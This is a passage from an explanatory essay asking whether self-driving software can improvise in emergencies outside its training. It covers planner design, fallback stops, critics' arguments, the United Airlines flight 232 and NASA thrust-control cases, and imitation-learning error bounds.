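# Can self-driving software improvise in an emergency it has never met?

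## How self-driving software chooses what to do

An automated driving system combines sensors, computers and software to do all the driving of a road vehicle within specified conditions, with no human driver responsible. Such systems run taxis in several cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Most of the public record comes from one operator, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, which reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

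Critics of self-driving software accept that it copes with ordinary traffic. But they argue that in an emergency outside its training, it can only repeat responses it already has and cannot devise a new one. Judging this objection requires knowing how the software chooses any action, including a routine one.

### Driverless systems and driver assistance

Many cars on sale can steer and brake for themselves on a motorway, but most of them don't count as automated under the scale the industry uses. That scale, from SAE International, an engineering society, runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and automated driving starts at Level 3. According to SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a Level 2 system supports the driver with both steering and speed while the driver supervises continually. A Level 3 system drives by itself under defined conditions,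 but a person must take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, is also limited to defined conditions, but no person has to take over to keep the risk down. A Level 5 system has the same independence without the limit on conditions.

An official text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, explains that only an automated system may let the driver disengage, because by definition it can manage every situation "reasonably expected" within its operational design domain. That domain is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed the system for. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), since replaced by a 2026 edition, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

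A car can still meet surprises inside a domain of this kind, even if the domain excludes snow or motorways. An example in the 2021 edition is a driverless car that meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain and cannot get past them without help. Most of the emergencies that interest the critics also happen on permitted streets in permitted weather.

### From sensor data to steering command

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a robotaxi is driving along a street with one lane each way. Ahead, a delivery van is double-parked in the robotaxi's lane with its hazard lights flashing, and a car is approaching in the opposite lane.

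The older, modular design divides the work among separate programs that run in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the stages. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks the area where the car can drive. In this case, the objects are a stationary van and a moving car, and the area is a lane on either side of a centre line. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The van will probably stay put and the oncoming car will probably keep its speed. Planning then produces a path for the robotaxi, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

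The planning stage is where something like a choice happens. A common method is to generate many candidate paths and give each one a cost:

cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule violations + w₃ × discomfort + w₄ × delay

The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term matters, and the software chooses the path with the lowest total. Suppose that passing the van at once would put the robotaxi in the opposite lane for the next six seconds. The oncoming car is 60 metres from the van and travelling at 10 metres a second, so it would arrive within those six seconds, and the collision term makes that path's total very high. Waiting behind the van indefinitely increases the delay term. On the path with the lowest total, the robotaxi slows down, lets the other car through and then goes round the van. The software repeats the calculation several times a second, so the plan changes if the van drives off.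 Engineers wrote the formula and the search procedure but did not specify this path in advance.

Modular systems are fairly easy to debug because engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next, but these handovers are also their weak point. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists error propagation among their main faults. If perception mistakes the double-parked van for the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, even a flawless planner will wait behind it. Information can also be lost. A courier walking away from the van with a parcel strongly suggests that the van will stay where it is, but the planner never receives this clue if the programmers gave the object list no field for it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said no list of variables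 is sufficient for good driving.

An end-to-end neural network avoids the handover by learning to go straight from sensor data to action. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* outlines EMMA, a Waymo research model that takes in camera images, a route command such as "go straight" and the car's recent motion. It outputs a series of waypoints, which are positions the car should pass through next. For the double-parked van, the waypoints would bend out round it and back. The network need not produce a box labelled "van" to do this, although some designs add object detection as a side task. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), this makes them more robust and easier to interpret.

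The meaning of "end-to-end" has become unclear. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, says it describes a way of training, not an architecture. In this kind of training, the error in the final path passes back through every component and is used to adjust each one. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly counts systems with distinct internal parts as end-to-end if training organises those parts around the driving itself.

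Waymo's current cars are of this mixed kind. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) and outputs objects together with learned numerical descriptions of them. A vision-language model, a network that handles images and text, runs beside it and was trained using Google's Gemini. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. The encoder would supply the van's exact position, and the vision-language model might add that someone is unloading it. Waymo's own example is a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it. Geometry alone would permit the car to drive past, but the vision-language model can prompt it to turn round or take another street. Waymo presents this as something the design allows and does not report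 a trip on which it happened.

Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space, so the faster encoder handles split-second reactions. The vision-language model, which has the broadest knowledge of the world, is therefore the component least able to help in an emergency that leaves only a second to react.

Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems as single networks. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that his team gave up its modular code because "codifying human values was really difficult". The newsletter Understanding AI suggests that companies on both sides exaggerate the contrast between single networks and modular systems, since Wayve's own diagram contains a separate "safety expert sub-system". The published descriptions seem to support this, though they all come from companies with a product to sell.

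### Where the behaviour comes from

Early planners relied heavily on hand-written rules. In Waymo's present design, rules are most visible at the end of the process, where a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says this layer also uses machine learning. The van shows the difficulty with any such filter. If the centre line is solid, the sensible way round the van may be illegal. A filter that applied the law strictly would hold the car there until the courier came back, so somebody has to build in an exception or teach the system one.

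In imitation learning, engineers train the network on recordings of human driving. They show it what the sensors recorded and adjust its internal weights until its output comes close to what the human driver did next. After enough examples of people passing double-parked vans, it passes them too. Waymo once relied heavily on such recordings, but it says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage. In the driverless data, software called the Critic flags driving that was less than good, and Waymo's systems generate better alternatives for the network to learn from.

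Simulation can supply emergencies that are too rare on the road. Replaying a recording is of limited use because the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the software does. In a closed-loop test, the simulated traffic reacts, so if the robotaxi swerves, the car behind it brakes. Waymo (2026) introduces a generative model for such tests and shows its software evading a wrong-way vehicle. The scene starts from a real event and continues with artificial camera and lidar images.

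In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties for them, and learns to favour those that score well. Because it isn't copying human examples, it can in principle find a manoeuvre that appears in no recording. However, it will not learn a manoeuvre that the simulator cannot represent or that is penalised by the reward function.

All of this happens before the drive. Waymo says it puts a corrected version of its software on the road only after simulation tests and a safety review. During an emergency, a car runs the last release it received, and any lessons from the event go into a later version.

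### When the software is unsure

The software represents uncertainty as numbers, such as a low confidence score for an object or similar probabilities for several predicted futures. The mildest response is to slow down, which gives the sensors more time and shortens the braking distance. The car can also send a question to a remote assistant, a person who answers or suggests a path while the software keeps control. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object apparently too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

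If the trip cannot or should not continue, the system seeks a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. ISO (2024), the international standards body, distinguishes stops in the traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. A guidance proposal for United Nations rules, which the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs summarises, adds the options of leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

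Stopping became the default partly because a Level 4 car has nobody to hand over to. A stationary car also adds no speed of its own to a collision, and braking in lane takes less knowledge of the surroundings than any other manoeuvre. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, is a severe critic of the industry, but in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* she calls it an important safety feature that these cars stop when they can no longer resolve uncertainty. Regulators have since built the idea into law. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The regulation's drafters wrote of a "mitigated risk condition", a weaker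 term than "minimal". China's mandatory standard, in force from July 2027, sets requirements for when a system must begin its minimum-risk strategy, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

A stopped car can cause a crash or block the road. Cummings describes a crash in June 2022 in which a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, braked hard halfway through a left turn. Its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, but that car was going too fast to do so. It went straight on and hit the stationary robotaxi, injuring people in both vehicles. Stopped robotaxis have also blocked streets, sometimes for hours, and kept emergency vehicles out. Once, about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the operations centre at the same time and trapped a motorist among them. A fault shared by a whole fleet can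 create dozens of obstacles at once, far more than a single human driver who freezes.

Whether a stop in a live lane should count as "minimal risk" is disputed. A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes separating the state a system can reach from the state it should be expected to reach. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in lane is both the best the system can do and all that should be expected of it. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in lane is then the best it can do, but it has still failed, because the vehicle itself could have reached the shoulder. Without this distinction, the essay argues, the standard is circular, because any system that reliably stops somewhere has by definition achieved its minimal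 risk condition and qualifies as Level 4.

In April 2026 SAE commented that the UN text neither defined an unsafe place to stop nor required manufacturers to report a stop in one (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). A company's count of successful fallbacks can therefore include cars that stopped somewhere dangerous.

### Rare events and unfamiliar ones

A trained response is an action that programming or training data already link to the kind of situation the car is in. For example, the car may slow behind a double-parked van, wait for a gap and go round it. This counts as the same response each time, even though the car's exact path varies.

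The industry loosely calls a rare situation an "edge case". Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. He thinks general vision software copes fairly well with odd objects, but that odd human behaviour is harder. Robotaxis can also struggle with situations too common to count as edge cases, and have repeatedly mishandled school buses.

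The long tail is the very large number of event types that are each rare but together common. Examples include a mattress on the carriageway and a loose horse. Suppose there are 10,000 such types and each turns up once in 10 million miles. A fleet then meets one every 1,000 miles on average, but a single car may go years without meeting any particular type. Ordinary driving is therefore a slow way to gather examples. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, has said that less than 1 per cent of the data its fleet collects is helpful. Olson goes further and argues that collecting cases can never cover the whole tail, because new ones keep appearing.

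A situation is out of distribution if the process that produced the training data would almost never produce it. A car driving the wrong way is rare on the road, but it lies within the training distribution once engineers have simulated it many times. Common situations can also fall outside the distribution. Cummings points out that a fleet may move to a city with a different type of bus, which its detection model has not learned even though one passes every ten minutes. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said the model had placed the rear of the bus where an ordinary bus would end, and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position.

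A situation can also be out of distribution when every object in it is familiar. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, compares the problem to Mad Libs, the fill-in-the-blanks word game, because one junction can combine so many strange things at once. Suppose the delivery van is parked on a slope and the courier has forgotten the handbrake. The robotaxi has stopped behind the van to wait for a gap, with a cyclist close behind it and a bus in the opposite lane, when the van begins to roll backwards with nobody at the wheel. Perception may label the van, the cyclist and the bus correctly, but prediction may still go wrong because nearly every reversing van in the recordings had a driver who would brake. The robotaxi has already stopped, which its designers chose as the safe state, but the van will hit it if it stays there.

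## What the claim says and what would count as improvising

A delivery van rolling backwards towards a stopped robotaxi is the kind of crisis that critics of automated driving have in mind. Their argument has three premises:

1. The software acts only in ways that its programming and training have fixed.
2. Some crises lie outside both the programming and the training.
3. A good outcome in such a crisis takes a solution that nobody supplied in advance.

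If all three are true, the software will fail in those crises, however well it drives the rest of the time. Earl, a poster on the maritime forum gCaptain, put it most bluntly when he wrote that automated systems "can't improvise". The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* gives a fuller argument. It claims that nobody knows how to build common sense into a computer, so developers must "anticipate and code every possible situation", and that machine learning helps only where they have supplied examples. The article suggests that there could be 1.4 billion such situations, one for each driver in the world. That number seems far too high, since many drivers would describe the same situation, such as encountering a deer.

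### What the critics assert

The best-known critics make narrower claims. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who led a research group at MIT and whose company, Rethink Robotics, sold robots to factories. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, he describes how roadworks closed the only permitted way out of his one-way street in Cambridge, Massachusetts. His only legal choice was to stay there, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. He suspects that cars will need human-level intelligence to handle all such cases. Yet he opens the essay by predicting that driverless cars "will get here" and that human driving will probably disappear within the lifetimes of many of his readers. When a reader objected, he replied that engineers would solve all of it in time, though his own neighbourhood might wait thirty years.

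Brooks objected to executives who promised driverless cars by 2020, but his own timetable has proved partly too pessimistic. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, accepts that Waymo has a service that looks like this, eight years early, but objects that it depends on remote human help. He also describes meeting an empty Waymo on his steep San Francisco street in November 2025, when a nine-foot load was hanging off the back of a FedEx truck. The car tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks walked towards it to make it back up. It eventually turned round, and he infers that a remote worker told it to. He thinks any human driver would have seen at once that the truck was going to leave uphill, and turned round. The anecdote is telling,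 but nobody outside Waymo can check his inference without the car's logs.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, comes closest to claiming that the software can only repeat itself. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023), he quotes his own 2016 complaint that the systems "are just memorizing things". A person who has seen few parades can still work out that a crowd is in the road and that it is best to wait, but a car may fail to match the crowd to anything it has stored. However, Marcus concludes that nobody has "yet" built a car that copes with the endless supply of outliers, and he wants researchers to look for new methods. He is criticizing one technology, and he wrote two years before Waymo described the vision-language model that now runs in its cars.

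Philip Koopman has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that meets one dangerous surprise every million miles. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up once in 100 million miles, so a billion miles of testing reveals each about ten times and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up once in 100 billion miles. The same billion miles then reveals about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. The car has the same record in both cases before the fixes, so engineers cannot tell from that record alone how many kinds of surprise there are.

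Koopman's view has since hardened. His 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, puts acceptable handling of new cases "easily a decade away", if anyone manages it at all. People, he writes, "muddle through" what they have never seen. Robotaxi companies in effect get that ability by employing remote assistants, which he considers sensible if they do it safely.

Missy Cummings raised a slightly different objection in IEEE Spectrum in 2023. She compared driving software to a chatbot, since both make a statistical guess at what comes next, whether a word or a steering input, and argued that neither can detect when its guess is too poor to act on. A car with that fault could still produce new manoeuvres. Cummings called it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause, and asked for stronger government oversight.

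None of the four argues that a machine could never improvise. Their more modest claims are easier to defend, because each premise of the general argument has a weak point.

### Objections to the premises

"Fixed by its programming and training" can mean that the program and its inputs together determine the output. That is true of ordinary software, but the output can still be new, as when a pocket calculator correctly multiplies two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before. The phrase can also mean that the output is already stored as a response. The argument depends on this second meaning, but a planner that searches doesn't have its output stored in advance.

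Suppose a planner chooses one of 9 steering angles and one of 7 rates of acceleration or braking every half second. Over three seconds it makes six choices, so it has 63⁶ possible sequences, or about 62.5 billion. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, contain about 12 billion three-second stretches. Even if no two stretches were alike, they would cover less than a fifth of the possible sequences. Most of the sequences are useless and a real planner samples only a few of them, but it clearly isn't choosing from recordings of past driving.

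The critics can reply that a new path may still be a bad one. If the software wrongly predicts that the runaway van will brake, it will rate staying put as safe and reject the better path. In 2016 Marcus contrasted driving with chess, saying that the brute-force methods behind the chess computer Deep Blue would not extend to the street. The rules of chess determine exactly what each move leads to, but on a road the software has to estimate it. The premise therefore survives in a weaker form. The software can compose responses that nobody recorded, but it selects them using a learned model of the world that may be wrong. How far such a model can generalize beyond its examples is partly a mathematical question, though for a network that outputs waypoints directly, with no visible search, it is mostly an experimental one.

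A different objection to the claim that some crises lie outside the training is that most crises are made of known parts. A reader whom Brooks addresses as Brad argued this in the comments under Brooks's essay. He wrote that development teams put every strange event they encounter into a simulator, then run a thousand variants that combine it with other things. He said that anything a person can think of in a few months is already in the simulator.

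Koopman answers that a combination can have a meaning that its parts lack. For example, a car may meet a stop sign on a pole with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the pole is loose, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car should stay until the sign is turned to "slow". Any decent training set contains signs, poles and pedestrians. But the number of combinations grows faster than anyone can simulate them, since 200 familiar objects and events can form about 65 million different groups of four. Many of those groups will call for the same response, so the number alone doesn't prove the critics right.

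Koopman weakens his own case when he writes that any car that makes a mistake without an equipment fault has, by definition, met an edge case. That definition rules out such mistakes in familiar situations, so evidence could not test the claim that unfamiliar situations cause the failures.

The remaining premise, that a good outcome requires a new solution, often fails because braking is enough. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He might have driven between them, but something looked odd, so he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a leash too thin for him to see. He offers this as a case of muddling through, but the hard part was noticing that something was wrong, since every driving system can slow down.

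But braking doesn't help a car that has already stopped in the path of the van, or one that is blocking an ambulance. Whether a response succeeds also depends on whose outcome has to be good. A car that avoids every collision of its own protects its passengers but may still leave someone else to die.

### A definition and three grades

To improvise is to put together a useful response under time pressure, using the means at hand, when no rule or example prescribes one for the situation. This excludes an engineer who spends a month on the problem, because there is no time pressure, and a driver who panics and gets lucky, because the response itself isn't useful. Every driver and every planner follows the rule "avoid a crash", but that rule names a goal without prescribing a response. If having a goal ruled out improvising, people couldn't improvise either. The definition doesn't require consciousness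 or understanding, so a machine could in principle satisfy it.

Improvisations differ a good deal in how far they depart from ordinary driving. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted set of rules and finds possibilities nobody had tried. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible, as when composers gave up the rule that a piece must have a home key.

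The runaway van can illustrate three corresponding grades of improvisation. The robotaxi might pull forward and turn sharply into a driveway entrance between two parked cars. Drivers make each of those movements every day, but perhaps never in that order for that reason. This is a new path, which is combinational and exploratory in Boden's terms. If there is no driveway, the car might detect that the pavement is empty and mount it, which is illegal in most places but harms nobody. This is a justified exception, in which the car sets aside a traffic rule because the rule's purpose, or a person in authority, requires it.

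If it is empty, the robotaxi might instead stay put with its brakes on and catch the slow-moving van before the van reaches the cyclist behind. Using the car as a barrier rather than as transport is a new means, and the goal has also changed, from finishing a trip to protecting a stranger. Boden would presumably call that transformational. A justified exception falls somewhere in between, because it drops one constraint for the occasion and leaves the rest of driving as it was.

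To a bystander, the robotaxi that shields the cyclist looks just like one that has frozen, because both stand still and get hit. An investigator could tell them apart only by changing the scene, for example by removing the cyclist and clearing the way behind. A car that stayed to protect someone should then reverse, while a car that stops by default will stay where it is.

### Hard cases on the road

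To count as improvising, a self-driving car must combine manoeuvres in a new way to solve a problem for which it had no ready answer. Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry, and the car behind brakes, cuts across an empty bus lane and passes between the ladder and a row of bollards with a hand's width to spare. If engineers had rehearsed falling ladders and narrow gaps in simulation until the software handled them reliably, the swerve was a trained response, even if it looked improvised. The exact path doesn't settle the question, because it varies even in trained responses.

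Mounting a kerb for an ambulance is harder, because the car must break a rule on purpose. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a red light with an ambulance stuck behind it, and its planner scores the options with the formula it used for the double-parked van. Waiting gets 2 penalty points for the car's own delay. Driving onto the empty pavement gets 53, which is 50 for the violation and 3 for the bump. The car waits, because the formula has no term for the ambulance's delay. If engineers add one worth 100 points, waiting gets 102 and the car mounts the kerb. But the car is then applying an exception that the engineers made.

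To make the exception on its own, the software would have to work out that the rule exists to protect people on the pavement and that nobody is there. It would also have to judge who is asking it to break the rule. Brooks points out that a police officer may wave a car onto the pavement to get it round an obstacle, and the car should probably obey. If a delivery driver whose truck is blocking the road makes the same gesture, the car probably shouldn't. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Koopman, who calls driving "a profoundly social experience". The hand signal is an example, because the right response depends on who gives it.

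A motorist in Germany gave a real example of a new means. On the evening of February 13, 2017, Manfred Kick was driving his Tesla north on the A9 motorway near Munich when he saw a Volkswagen Passat swerving out of control and hitting the guardrail, Holcombe reported for CNN. Kick drew level and saw the driver hanging motionless in his seat belt. He alerted the emergency services, moved in front of the Passat and braked gradually, letting it run into him from behind until both cars stopped, according to the fire services' report cited in The Local's *Tesla driver ‘saves lives’ with amazing Autobahn rescue maneuver* (2017). "I had to stop his car somehow, otherwise it would have continued forever," he said, in a translation printed by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

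The manoeuvre worked because Kick kept the difference in speed small. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the closing speed. If the Passat was doing 80 kilometres an hour and the Tesla 75, the impact had about 1/256 of the energy of hitting a parked car at 80. After that, the Tesla's brakes slowed both vehicles.

An ordinary planner would have ruled out Kick's maneuver early, because its collision term exists to prevent contact and Kick was trying to cause it. He also had to infer from a slumped body that the Passat would not stop by itself, and decide that a stranger's life mattered more than his journey and the damage to his car. A robotaxi company might reasonably forbid its cars to make that decision, because a deliberate collision puts passengers at risk who never agreed to it. If a fleet never attempts such a rescue, the reason may therefore be company policy and not a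 limit of the software.

### United Airlines flight 232

The clearest case of improvising a new means comes from aviation. On July 19, 1989, a DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Denver to Chicago when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, found that the debris had disabled all three hydraulic systems, which moved every control surface on the aircraft. The first officer could not control the plane as it entered a descending right turn. The captain took over and could not control it with the flight controls either, but when he reduced thrust on the left engine, the wings began to level.

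For the next three-quarters of an hour the crew controlled the aircraft with thrust from the two remaining engines. An off-duty training pilot who had been sitting in first class came forward and took the throttles, one in each hand. More thrust on one side swings the nose towards the other side, and the aircraft then rolls into a turn. More thrust on both sides raises the nose, because the engines hang below the centre of gravity. An aircraft without working elevators tends to porpoise, which means it repeatedly descends, gains speed and therefore lift, climbs and slows. On this flight each cycle took about 60 seconds. The pilots had to damp that motion with engines that respond late, while countering a constant pull to the right.

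They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but could not safely manoeuvre to the intended runway and approached a closed one instead. The aircraft hit the ground at about 215 knots, descending at 1,620 feet a minute, and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the crash and one more died a month later. The other 184 survived.

No checklist covered this. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems too remote to need a procedure, and an airline vice-president told reporters that it was thought "extremely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Struggle to Gain Control of Jet Told*. The closest exercise the pilots had done in a simulator left one system working. The crisis was outside their training and nobody had supplied a solution, but people found one in minutes.

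Even so, the NTSB gave some of the credit to the airline's training in cockpit teamwork, which had taught crews for a decade to pool ideas and use whoever could help. The case therefore doesn't support a simple contrast between training and improvisation, because the pilots had learned how to work on unfamiliar problems, though not this one. The improvised method also wasn't good enough to land the plane safely. In the investigators' simulator tests, other DC-10 pilots could control speed, direction or rate of descent separately, but hardly ever all at once. The board concluded that training for such a landing would not help and that the damaged aircraft could not have landed successfully. It added that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

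Software later did much better. *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) describes NASA software that steers an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, by engine thrust alone. The pilot sets the desired direction and angle of climb or descent on the ordinary autopilot controls. The computer compares those settings with what the aircraft is doing and converts the difference into thrust commands, equal on both sides for climbing and unequal for turning. It also measures how fast the aircraft is pitching, rolling and yawing, and continually adjusts the thrust to damp the swings that the human pilots had been unable to control.

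The MD-11 first landed this way on August 29, 1995, flown by the research pilot Gordon Fullerton, according to NASA. A safety pilot made one small correction with the elevators just before touchdown. The next landing needed no correction, and the plane came down on the centreline at 4 feet a second. Flight 232 had hit the ground at 27 feet a second. Part of that difference is due to the test aircraft being undamaged and having its flaps partly extended. But Burcham and colleagues found that pilots working the throttles by hand had great difficulty landing safely in every type of aircraft they tested, so most of the improvement probably came from the program.

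### When a program repeats an improvisation

It would be odd to say that the NASA program improvises, because it has a rule for exactly this emergency, which took about three years to develop. By the definition above, steering with the engines was improvisation when the crew of flight 232 did it and became a trained response when engineers programmed it. The physical act is the same, so whether it counts as improvising also depends on what the performer already had to work with.

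Boden made a related distinction between an idea that is new to the person who has it and one that is new in history. Steering by thrust was not new in history when the crew of flight 232 did it in 1989. Burcham and colleagues list several aircraft types whose crews had to rely on the throttles after control failures, and one of those emergencies, on a Japan Airlines Boeing 747, happened in 1985. The crew of flight 232 still improvised, because they had no procedure to follow. The same standard applies to a robotaxi. It has improvised if it works out for itself how to stop a car with an unconscious driver, even though Manfred Kick did so earlier, but not if a programmer read about Kick and wrote the manoeuvre into an update.

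Programming a response is also different from programming a way of finding responses. People gave the NASA software the idea of using engines as a rudder, but nobody wrote down the sequence of thrust changes that corrected for a gust of warm air 100 feet above the runway. The program computed that sequence in flight, although its control law covered such disturbances. A planner has more freedom when it searches for a way past an obstacle. If it finds one where it had no ready answer, the result can still count as improvising even though engineers wrote the search, just as a jazz solo can still be improvised after years of practice.

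For passengers, the distinction may matter less than the result. A programmed copy of an improvisation can be more reliable than the original, and a company can install it in every car it owns. But the copy cannot help in the first emergency of its kind unless somebody imagined that emergency beforehand, and the NASA software does not refute this part of the critics' argument. Programmed copies also make improvisation hard to document, because a bystander who films a robotaxi doing something ingenious cannot know whether engineers had already rehearsed the same scene in a simulator.

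## What theory says about learning from examples and rare events

A programmed response helps only in an emergency that somebody has anticipated. In any other emergency, self-driving software depends on what it has learned from examples. Researchers have worked out some limits of such learning mathematically. Most of their results concern the critics' second premise, that some emergencies are covered by neither the programming nor the training.

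### How copying errors compound

In imitation learning, software learns to copy recordings of a human driver, whom researchers call the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why this is harder than ordinary pattern recognition. A car that steers slightly wrong changes what its cameras see next, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next photograph. The car may end up in a position the expert never got into, where the recordings offer little guidance and further errors are likely.

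Their result puts a ceiling on the damage. Suppose the software picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert met, and a drive consists of T decisions. If each decision can cost at most 1, then:

extra cost of the copy ≤ ε × T²

For example, ε = 0.0001 means one error in 10,000 decisions, and T = 1,000 means 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. At those values, the software would average 0.1 mistakes per drive if errors had no after-effects. If one error can lead to others, the upper limit on that average is εT², which is 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100 mistakes.

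The square comes from two effects that multiply. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is about 10 per cent. When there is an error, the first one comes on average about halfway through the drive, and in the worst case the car gets all 500 remaining decisions wrong. The average is then about 50 mistakes per drive, and the theorem's simpler formula gives a limit twice as high. If the drive were twice as long, a first error would be about twice as likely and would have about twice as many decisions after it.

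The ceiling has to cover the least forgiving task imaginable, so it doesn't predict how many mistakes a typical task will produce. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a task that comes fairly close to this worst case. The software predicts a sequence and uses each item to predict the next, so one error in effect puts it out of step until a second error happens to put it back. The paper's formula for this task gives about 47 mistakes in 1,000 steps. Driving is usually more forgiving, because a car that has drifted ten centimetres to the left is somewhere human drivers also drift, and the recordings show them steering back. The ceiling also becomes useless on long drives, because after 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes, it allows every decision to be a mistake.

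The error rate in the formula is an average, so software with a rate of one in 10,000 could drive perfectly on ordinary streets but always fail in the one situation in 10,000 that involves a runaway vehicle.

For software that only copies, the theorem somewhat supports the second premise. A small mistake of its own can put such a car in a situation its training data doesn't cover, even if it meets nothing strange.

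### Training on the software's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train the software on the expert's driving. They then let the software drive and ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it got into. If it drifted towards the kerb, the expert's answer might be "steer left". The engineers add these answers to the original data, retrain the software on everything, and repeat. After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the software's errors tend to produce.

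Apart from a small constant, the new ceiling is:

extra cost of the copy ≤ u × ε × T

The term u is the largest number of mistakes that one wrong action can add to the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the example gives 0.1 extra mistakes, compared with the earlier upper limit of 100. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because ε now means the error rate in situations the software gets itself into, and training may not reduce that rate as far. In tests, Ross and colleagues used DAgger to teach software to steer in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros., and DAgger did better than earlier methods.

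The improvement depends on an expert being able to correct the software's mistakes. A good driver can correct a drift within the lane in a second or so, which keeps u small. If the software has driven onto a level crossing as the barriers come down, even the best driver may not get the car off in time. In the worst case u grows in proportion to T, and the new ceiling is then no better than the old one. Mistakes in an emergency are often hard to correct, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest in the situations that worry critics most.

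DAgger also covers only the situations that arise while the software is practising. For example, a courier may forget the handbrake and let a delivery van roll backwards, but the data will include this only if it happens during a practice drive. Waymo's Critic, the program that flags poor driving in the company's fleet, has a similar limit when it works from recorded drives, although engineers can invent further cases in simulation.

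### The long tail

In the earlier example, 10,000 kinds of surprise each turn up once in 10 million miles, so a fleet meets one every 1,000 miles on average. If engineers fix 100 kinds, they remove only 1 per cent of the surprises, and the average gap grows to 1,010 miles.

More driving would solve this. After 10 million miles, the fleet would have met about 6,300 of the 10,000 kinds of rare event. After 100 million miles, less than one kind would remain unmet on average. If engineers fixed each kind the first time they saw it, a fleet with Waymo's mileage would already have fixed virtually all of them.

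The harder case is a heavy tail, in which some kinds are far rarer than others but so numerous that together they still matter. An invented example with three groups shows the effect:

| Number of kinds | Each kind turns up once in | The whole group causes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million miles | one surprise per 10,000 miles |
| 10,000 | 100 million miles | one surprise per 10,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion miles | one surprise per 10,000 miles |

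At the start, this fleet meets a surprise about every 3,300 miles. After 10 million miles of finding and fixing surprises, the first group is almost gone, and the fleet meets one about every 5,300 miles. After a billion miles, a hundred times as far, the second group is gone too, and surprises come about every 11,000 miles, roughly half as often as at 10 million miles.

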